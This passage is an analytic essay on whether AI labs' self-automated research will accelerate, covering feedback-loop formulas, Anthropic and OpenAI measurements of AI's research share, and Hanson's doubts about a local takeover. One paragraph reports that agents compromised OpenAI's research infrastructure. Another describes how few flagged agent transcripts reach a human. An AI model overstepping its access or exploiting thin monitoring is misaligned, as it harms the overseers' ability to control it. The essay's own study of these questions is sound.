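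The copies' work at first takes 90% of a project's time. Once the copies are three times as fast, a ten-week project takes four weeks, three for their work and one for the people's, so their share of the time falls to 75%. From then on progress slows, although copies still do nine tenths of the tasks. At the peak rate of progress, the lab's software improves only about 8% faster than at the start.

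In this calculation nothing can replace the human week. In a milder case, the lab can make up for scarce human work with more AI work. If nobody has time to pick the best of 20 ideas, for example, copies might test all 20. A standard formula for this is:

F = H^(1−s) · (C·A)^s

*F* is research effort, *H* is human labor, C·A is AI labor as before, and *s* is the AI share of the work. A 1% increase in AI labor raises research effort by about *s*%, however much AI labor the lab already has. With a fixed human staff and fixed compute, the condition for acceleration becomes:

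s·λ > β

Cunningham and colleagues describe two feedback loops, and only the one that runs through AI gets weaker, from λ to *s*λ. If *s* is 0.9, the accelerating lab still accelerates, but each doubling of efficiency takes 92% as long as the last instead of 87%. If *s* is below 0.75, the lab slows down.

We can also write the condition as *r* > 1/*s*. The central estimates of *r* for AI software run from 1.2 to 1.9, so the AI share, *s*, would have to be above 83% if *r* is 1.2 and above 53% if *r* is 1.9. But a lab can't find *s* by counting the tasks that AI does, because *s* measures how strongly research responds to AI labor.

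Real research probably falls between the two cases. Extra tests can replace some careful choosing if the lab has the chips to run them. It is harder to see what would replace a person who notices that the whole team is measuring the wrong thing.

The human share can also shrink. If copies take over nine tenths of what people still do, the limit in the strict case rises from 10 times to 100 times. A lab could therefore keep speeding up for a long time by handing over more tasks, but it would need copies with new abilities, since more copies of the same model wouldn't help.

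In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark are more optimistic about partial automation. They argue that even if the company's model, Claude, never becomes good at choosing research directions, the evidence still implies compounding acceleration, because people would do only the single-digit percentage of the work that involves setting direction. If that share is 5%, research in the strict case could become at most 20 times as fast. That gain would be enormous, but it would compound only if AI work made up for scarce human work or the 5% kept falling.

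### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much of a lab's research AI was doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures this on a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured automation in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the level of automation.

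Chan and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. More than 90% of the work that month was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. IT之家 dates the earlier figure for work that Claude led, under 1%, to February rather than March.

These figures give a rough speed-up if we treat them as shares of the time people used to spend. Suppose the 26% now takes no human time, another 64% is collaborative, and the last 10% takes as long as before. If collaboration halves the time a task takes, the staff work 2.4 times as fast. If it saves only a quarter of the time, they work 1.7 times as fast. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the collaborative work, which the 26% figure leaves out. Supervision also takes time, so both results are somewhat too high.

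Anthropic's figures for code are higher. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so the true share is probably higher. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

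"AI writes 80% of the code" can mean that AI writes 80% of the lines engineers add to the codebase, or only that it plays some part in 80% of the coding, for example by suggesting how a line could end. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* pointed out this ambiguity when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same percentage for his company. Brockman's wording fitted the weaker meaning better.

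OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) focuses on how much the company's researchers use coding agents. It counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The top tenth were using more than $7,000 a day. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, it had reached 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday.

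OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The announcement fits with the 100-fold rise in agents' share of research compute that the company reported in July.

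### More code and more tokens

None of these numbers measures research output. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to produce, people choose to write different code. One Anthropic engineer had Claude produce more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, and estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would have done without AI, so the fixes, though useful, didn't save the company four years of work.

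In an earlier survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as making convenient tools or exploring ideas that hadn't been worth the effort.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. He notes that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, engineers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output by coding faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would need to have spent at least seven eighths of their time coding, which seems too high. So either AI sped up their other work too, or much of the new code needed little other work because it mattered less.

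Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

Tokens measure research output even less directly, because they are an input to research. Some of the growth in tokens comes from the switch from chatbots to agents, which write many more tokens as they read files, run programs and correct their mistakes. OpenAI found that the median token output of its research staff's AI tools rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. It also rose 13-fold in the legal department, though the company's lawyers probably didn't get close to 13 times as much done.

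By the earlier cost estimates, replacing an hour of expert labor costs roughly $6, so $600 a day would buy each researcher 100 hours of work, about as much as a dozen full-time assistants would do. Yet in the figures Naam cites, the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

Even the 1.6-fold rise may not be entirely due to AI. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its compute has also grown significantly since 2025. The count can also include experiments that fail or confirm what everybody already expected. A better measure would count improvements that reach a finished model, weighted by how much each one helps, but OpenAI says measures closer to research progress are hard to develop and check.

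### Self-reported speed-ups

Asking researchers how much more they produce with AI avoids some of these problems. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on regardless, which excludes jobs like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much.

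Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers gave a range of 1.4 to 2 times.

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and the questions lacked detail and were poorly framed. METR also cited its own past difficulty in getting well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

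Even if the fourfold figure is right, overall progress would speed up by less than that. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a gain of about 40-fold and argues that a gain that large would much more than double progress. The essay's guess is that making researchers five times as fast would be enough to double it. By its reading, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times.

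These guesses give very different results for the same staff. If each doubling of researchers' speed raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, a fourfold gain in speed makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's, and 1.8 times on Redwood Research's. So how much a productivity gain speeds up progress matters at least as much as the exact size of the gain.

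METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal evidence for the assessment. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before.

This is better evidence than a poll, because METR looked at more than staff beliefs. But outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

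A doubling over a year is also more than we would expect from AI assistance alone, given Anthropic's spring estimate. AI may have been helping much more by October than in March, or the spring estimate may have been too low. More chips and more staff could also have sped up research, without any help from copies.

### Choosing problems and judging results

Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible without changing the program's results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, but the comparison between models is fair.

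In a second experiment, Anthropic left more to the agents, giving them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%.

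The agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond programming. But they had a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Without a score, the agents would have had no simple way to tell which ideas were working.

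Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

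The researchers had done badly in all of these moments, so the test favored the models. In another 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A lab that always followed the model would avoid some mistakes but abandon a lot of good decisions. To benefit, the lab needs someone to judge which situation it is in.

At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for a very small fraction of the tokens that agents write. This is weak evidence that agents do little planning, since a good research plan might fill one page while the code to carry it out fills hundreds. The frequency of human intervention is stronger evidence that agents still depend on people. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A lab can't yet leave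 a thousand agents alone for a month if they often need correction during an afternoon's work.

AI copies are taking over debugging faster than they are taking over judgment. When an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, where a person would have needed two to three days. At OpenAI, researchers post fewer requests for technical help than they used to, and one team has stopped holding its regular help sessions. Some cases are still hard, and one Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and it's no longer clear what the work was about.

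People who delegate most of the details to AI may lose some of the understanding they need for the work they still do. This could slow their work, an effect that Amdahl's law leaves out.

Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing problems matters most. They reply that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. They also think research judgment may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. The rise from 51% to 64% is weak evidence for this, but five months of data on selected moments can't show how far the rise will continue.

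### How long people stay in the loop

Researchers expected this division of labor before labs could measure it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI gets good at programming, then becomes more autonomous, and eventually makes its own discoveries.

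Field and colleagues divide the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, AI makes researchers faster, but human oversight still limits the pace. In the second, AI handles parts of the research by itself while people set the direction. In the third, AI runs whole research cycles. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck at that point and said that companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

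By Anthropic's own measure, most of its research had reached something like the second stage within a year of the interviews. The researchers interviewed disagreed about what would follow, and those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at frontier labs. They were not a typical group, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI.

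People could be needed to check the copies' work for longer than they are needed to choose problems. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because staff now submit so much more code. An automatic reviewer helps, but when the company ran it on past code changes, it caught only about a third of the bugs that had caused failures of its website.

Anthropic also watches what its agents do. According to IT之家, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to a person. If the lab ran 100 times as many agents and people kept reading the same fraction, they would have 5,000 transcripts to read every week. The lab would then have to hire more reviewers, rely more on AI to check AI, or slow down.

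People may keep doing some research even after AI copies could do it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI being able to do research as well and as cheaply as people and a lab handing the research over to it. Regulation or slow adoption could delay that handover for some time after AI is capable of the work. At OpenAI, people still decide which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

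In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. On August 7, people at OpenAI decided to restrict work on its Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analyzed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

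## How an AI lab's loop differs from an ordinary firm's

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked why anyone should expect more from a self-improving AI project than from a firm that keeps improving its own tools. Engineers at a chip company, for example, design each new chip on computers that contain earlier ones.

### What an improvement pays for

Suppose the company finds a way to make its chips twice as fast. The new chip sells well, and the profit pays for more engineers, whom the company has to hire from competitors or universities. The faster chips also speed up the engineers' simulations. If they used to spend a tenth of their time waiting for simulations, halving the wait lets them get about 5% more done.

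An AI lab gets both benefits from a better model, since it can sell access to the model and its staff can use it. If copies of the model do the research, the lab also gets more researchers. At the accelerating lab from the earlier example, where λ is 0.8, doubling software efficiency makes research 74% faster, compared with 5% at the chip company.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast in February 2026 that the frontier labs' effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and become more capable every month. A lab could get much of that growth by giving tasks to AI for the first time and buying more chips, so the growth alone wouldn't prove that the lab's research was enlarging its workforce.

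The chip company could do the same by renting AI engineers from a lab. AI already helps to design chips, as Chan and colleagues note. The company's labor would then get cheaper and better whenever the lab improved its models. But unlike the lab, which makes its own researchers, the company would contribute little to those improvements through its own discoveries.

### How soon an improvement comes back

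A new chip design doesn't help the engineers who designed it until the chips are made and installed in their computers, which can easily take a couple of years. An AI lab can start using a more efficient way of running its model almost immediately, and a better way of training it after one training run.

The delay limits how fast improvements can compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a formula for this limit in terms of its reproduction number, *R*, and the time τ that an improvement takes to come back as greater research ability. However fast the research itself goes, the effect of a small extra improvement can't grow at a continuous rate above:

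ln *R* ÷ τ

Suppose *R* is 1.2 at both firms. If an improvement takes three years to feed back into the chip company's own work, its effect grows by at most 6% a year. If it takes three months at the lab, the effect can roughly double every year.

An improvement also reaches more of the workforce at an AI lab than at an ordinary firm, because new weights make every copy of the AI better at once, while engineers have to learn a new method one by one. But some of the benefit may get lost on the way to the next model, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* multiplies the potential gain by the share that gets through. Suppose the potential gain is 1.5 times what the lab needs to offset rising difficulty. If slow reviews and failed tests lose 40% of it, *R* is only 0.9 (0.6 × 1.5), and the effects of each improvement fade from one development cycle to the next. The lab's models would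 be good enough to sustain acceleration if its organization lost less of the gain. A lab could keep many people in the process and still lose very little if they checked and used the AI's results quickly.

Both firms depend on suppliers. The chip company needs design software, universities that train engineers, and a factory, which often belongs to another company. The lab needs chips, electricity and data centers. As copies take over its research, the lab relies less on universities but more on chips, because its researchers run on them.

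### A test with outside inputs held fixed

We can use the definition of self-sustaining acceleration to test whether the lab's loop is different in kind. The test is whether each firm's progress could still speed up if it stopped hiring people and buying equipment.

The chip company fails the test. Its engineers can keep designing better chips, but those chips can help them only as new equipment, which the test rules out. Earlier ideas may still make later ones easier to find, but in ordinary industries this effect is too weak to cause acceleration by itself. The lab could pass because its improvements are changes to software, which runs on the chips it already has. On the rough figures Cunningham and colleagues use, no lab passes yet.

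The result of the test also depends on what we count as outside. A chip factory, for example, is outside the chip company but inside the world economy. Ord describes a 1993 finding by the economist Michael Kremer that over most of human history, the population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which fed more people, so growth sped up. Humanity would therefore have passed the test for a very long time, until richer families began having fewer children.

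This is a good argument for continuity, and a better one than the observation that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement. Workforces have grown through their own discoveries before. In an AI lab, that growth would happen inside a single firm, and a new researcher would take seconds to start instead of decades to grow up.

### A small change in automation, a different pattern of growth

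A firm can move gradually from the ordinary pattern to the new one. Chan and colleagues point out that as AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, each advance in software speeds up more of the work than the last one did.

With fixed staff and compute, progress accelerates when *s*λ > β, where *s* is the AI share of the work, so raising *s* can lead to acceleration. In the table, λ is 0.8, β is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

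| AI share of the work, *s* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 10th doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.43 times | 154 |
| 50% | 1.15 times | 20.9 |
| 70% | 1.03 times | 7.7 |
| 75% | the same | 6.0 |
| 80% | 0.97 times | 4.7 |
| 100% | 0.87 times | 1.7 |

A firm whose computers do a small part of the research belongs near the top of the table. Raising AI's share of the work from 70% to 80% changes the length of the next doubling by only about 5%, which staff would hardly notice. But it crosses a threshold at 75%, below which progress keeps slowing down unless the firm adds people or chips, and above which it keeps speeding up.

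More chips speed up research on either side of this threshold, but in the basic model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, they don't move a lab across it. A lab that doubles its budget and then its rate of progress may still be on the same side as an ordinary firm.

A lab may also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI can improve only one of two algorithms that a lab's models need. Suppose each uses half of the compute. If AI makes its algorithm ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on that algorithm can never make the system more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. Acceleration then stops until AI can improve the other algorithm. They think such spurts are likely, because AI will very likely be better at some parts of model training than others. It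 might do well at making models cheaper to run, where a lab can quickly check the result, and less well at finding new model designs.

### Feedback through chips and revenue

Real labs keep buying chips, and the money and technology for those chips can come partly from AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes researchers in others more productive, so better AI software can help chip designers, and better chips can help software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these feedback loops outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

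A case with only two sectors, software and chips, shows how loops can combine. Suppose that software which is 1% better speeds up further software progress by *a*% and chip progress by *c*%. Chips that are 1% better speed up further chip progress by *d*% and software progress by *b*%. Neither sector accelerates alone if *a* and *d* are below 1, but the two accelerate together if:

b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

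The right-hand side measures how far the sectors fall short of reproducing their own improvements without each other. If *a* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09, which is larger, so progress accelerates in both sectors. With more sectors, the test uses a matrix of all these effects. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition as a dominant eigenvalue above 1, which means that the network as a whole more than reproduces each improvement.

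Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The result still holds when some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation advances fast enough.

The simulation's most surprising result is that it gives a reason to expect acceleration with only modest automation in other sectors. It gives a much weaker reason to expect any particular year. Six years leaves time for many improvements in software, but perhaps only one or two generations of new chip factories. Ord's theorem also rules out the infinity unless the turns of the loop keep getting shorter, which is hard to achieve when they include building factories.

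Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops are more likely to work but slower than the software loop, because new chip designs have to be manufactured and higher production needs more factories.

Ordinary firms also have the revenue loop. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that combines this loop with AI's contribution to research, and we can put rough numbers into it for an AI lab.

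By their estimates, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%, and a 2.7-fold increase in training compute or software efficiency adds 6.5 points. With a return to research of 1, AI's contribution has a strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

Now let *y* be the proportional increase in the lab's revenue from one more point, and suppose the lab spends its revenue on chips. Leaving data aside, the training chips add 6.5*y*. If two thirds of the research budget goes to compute for experiments and copies, those chips add another 4.3*y*. Acceleration then requires:

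0.59 + 6.5y + 4.3y > 1

This is true if each point raises revenue by more than about 3.8%. If AI contributed nothing to research, the threshold would be about 9%. So an ordinary firm could accelerate through sales alone, but only if its customers responded much more strongly.

Nobody has measured *y*. Labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and the index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 in at most about a year and a half. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, *y* would be up to about 10%, and even half of that would be enough for acceleration. But some of the growth came from customers just starting to use AI, and labs have paid for most of their spending with investors' money. Progress has so far been largely steady, so *y* may be well below 10%, or the loop may be too slow to show up yet.

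Construction and finance determine how fast this loop runs. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Customers can be slow too. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI hadn't affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

A lab's revenue also may not grow as quickly as its research advances. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. Copies could improve rapidly at writing training software while remaining mediocre at running a warehouse. The software loop might then accelerate while revenue grew slowly, and the lab would have to do its research with the chips it could already afford.

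### One lab or the whole field

Progress could accelerate across the industry without any lab getting far ahead, and a lab could get far ahead by buying most of the chips, even if its progress never became self-sustaining. Hanson's doubts since 2008 have mostly been about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

Hanson set them out again in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He accepted that smarter machines might greatly increase economic growth, and that the growth might be uneven. But he found the idea of a "local explosion" implausible. In such an explosion, a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would go within weeks from being weaker than one person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world.

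To do that, Hanson argued, the project would have to innovate faster than everyone else put together. Feedback gives it little advantage if better software helps outsiders improve software almost as much. The project can keep its discoveries secret, but then it loses the revenue that would help it grow.

Hanson also thought there was no single place to improve intelligence, because he saw it as the ability to do many different mental tasks, using thousands of specialized modules that each need improving. He compared people who imagine a single superintelligent project to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it and waving it about in the town square.

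One reader replied that a new way of looking at a problem can matter more than better parts, and gave the example of the shipping container, which transformed trade using existing ships, trucks and ports. But ports around the world had to buy new cranes and rebuild their docks before containers could have that effect, which somewhat supports Hanson.

Language models are stronger evidence against Hanson. One general training method now improves many abilities together, so a lab doesn't need to build thousands of modules by hand. A single new design, the transformer, also made a large difference, which he had never seen happen in his nine years as an AI researcher. But the transformer's largest gains came only with a lot of compute, which fits his remark that good ideas usually have to wait for cheap hardware. He also wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now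 looks far too slow.

In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson still doubts foom, a sudden local takeover by AI, but expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually. Hanson thinks the planet's future rulers are highly unlikely to be very similar to us.

Hanson's point about competitors still holds, since they can run copies too. But even if a competitor has the same loop, acceleration makes a fixed lead in time more valuable. Suppose a rival follows the accelerating lab's path six months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling of efficiency, its software is twice as efficient as the rival's. When it completes its tenth, the rival has completed seven, so the leader's software is eight times as efficient. If both followed the slowing lab's path instead, the leader's advantage would shrink to about 10%.

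Ord warns that a wider gap of this kind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues add that checks on power within and between states work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform the others.

But Hanson compared the project with the whole world, so chips matter as well as software. Suppose the leader has a tenth of the world's AI chips and everyone else uses its methods after some delay. If we count research labor as chips times efficiency, the others together have 90 units. The table shows how many units the leader has when it completes its tenth doubling.

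| Delay before others have the same software | Leader's research labor | Everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 | 90 |
| 4 months | 44 | 90 |
| 6 months | 80 | 90 |

Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. With that delay, the leader would still have only half as much research labor as everyone else combined. With a six-month delay, it would have nearly as much as they do, using a tenth of the chips. Leaks and published research therefore strongly affect whether one lab pulls away, and an accelerating lab would have more reason to keep its best model to itself.

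Secrecy can also slow the lab that practices it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that labs that share improvements can accelerate together even when none could alone. For example, suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. The effects of their improvements would fade if the labs worked separately, but sharing raises the reproduction number to 1.1, so the effects compound.

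If one lab then hides its discoveries but still uses the other's, its reproduction number falls back to 0.7, because the other lab can no longer build on the hidden discoveries to make new ones that the first lab could use. This is another form of Hanson's argument about isolation, and it is strong while each lab's own reproduction number is below 1. Once a lab's own copies bring that number above 1, the lab can keep accelerating without outside help.
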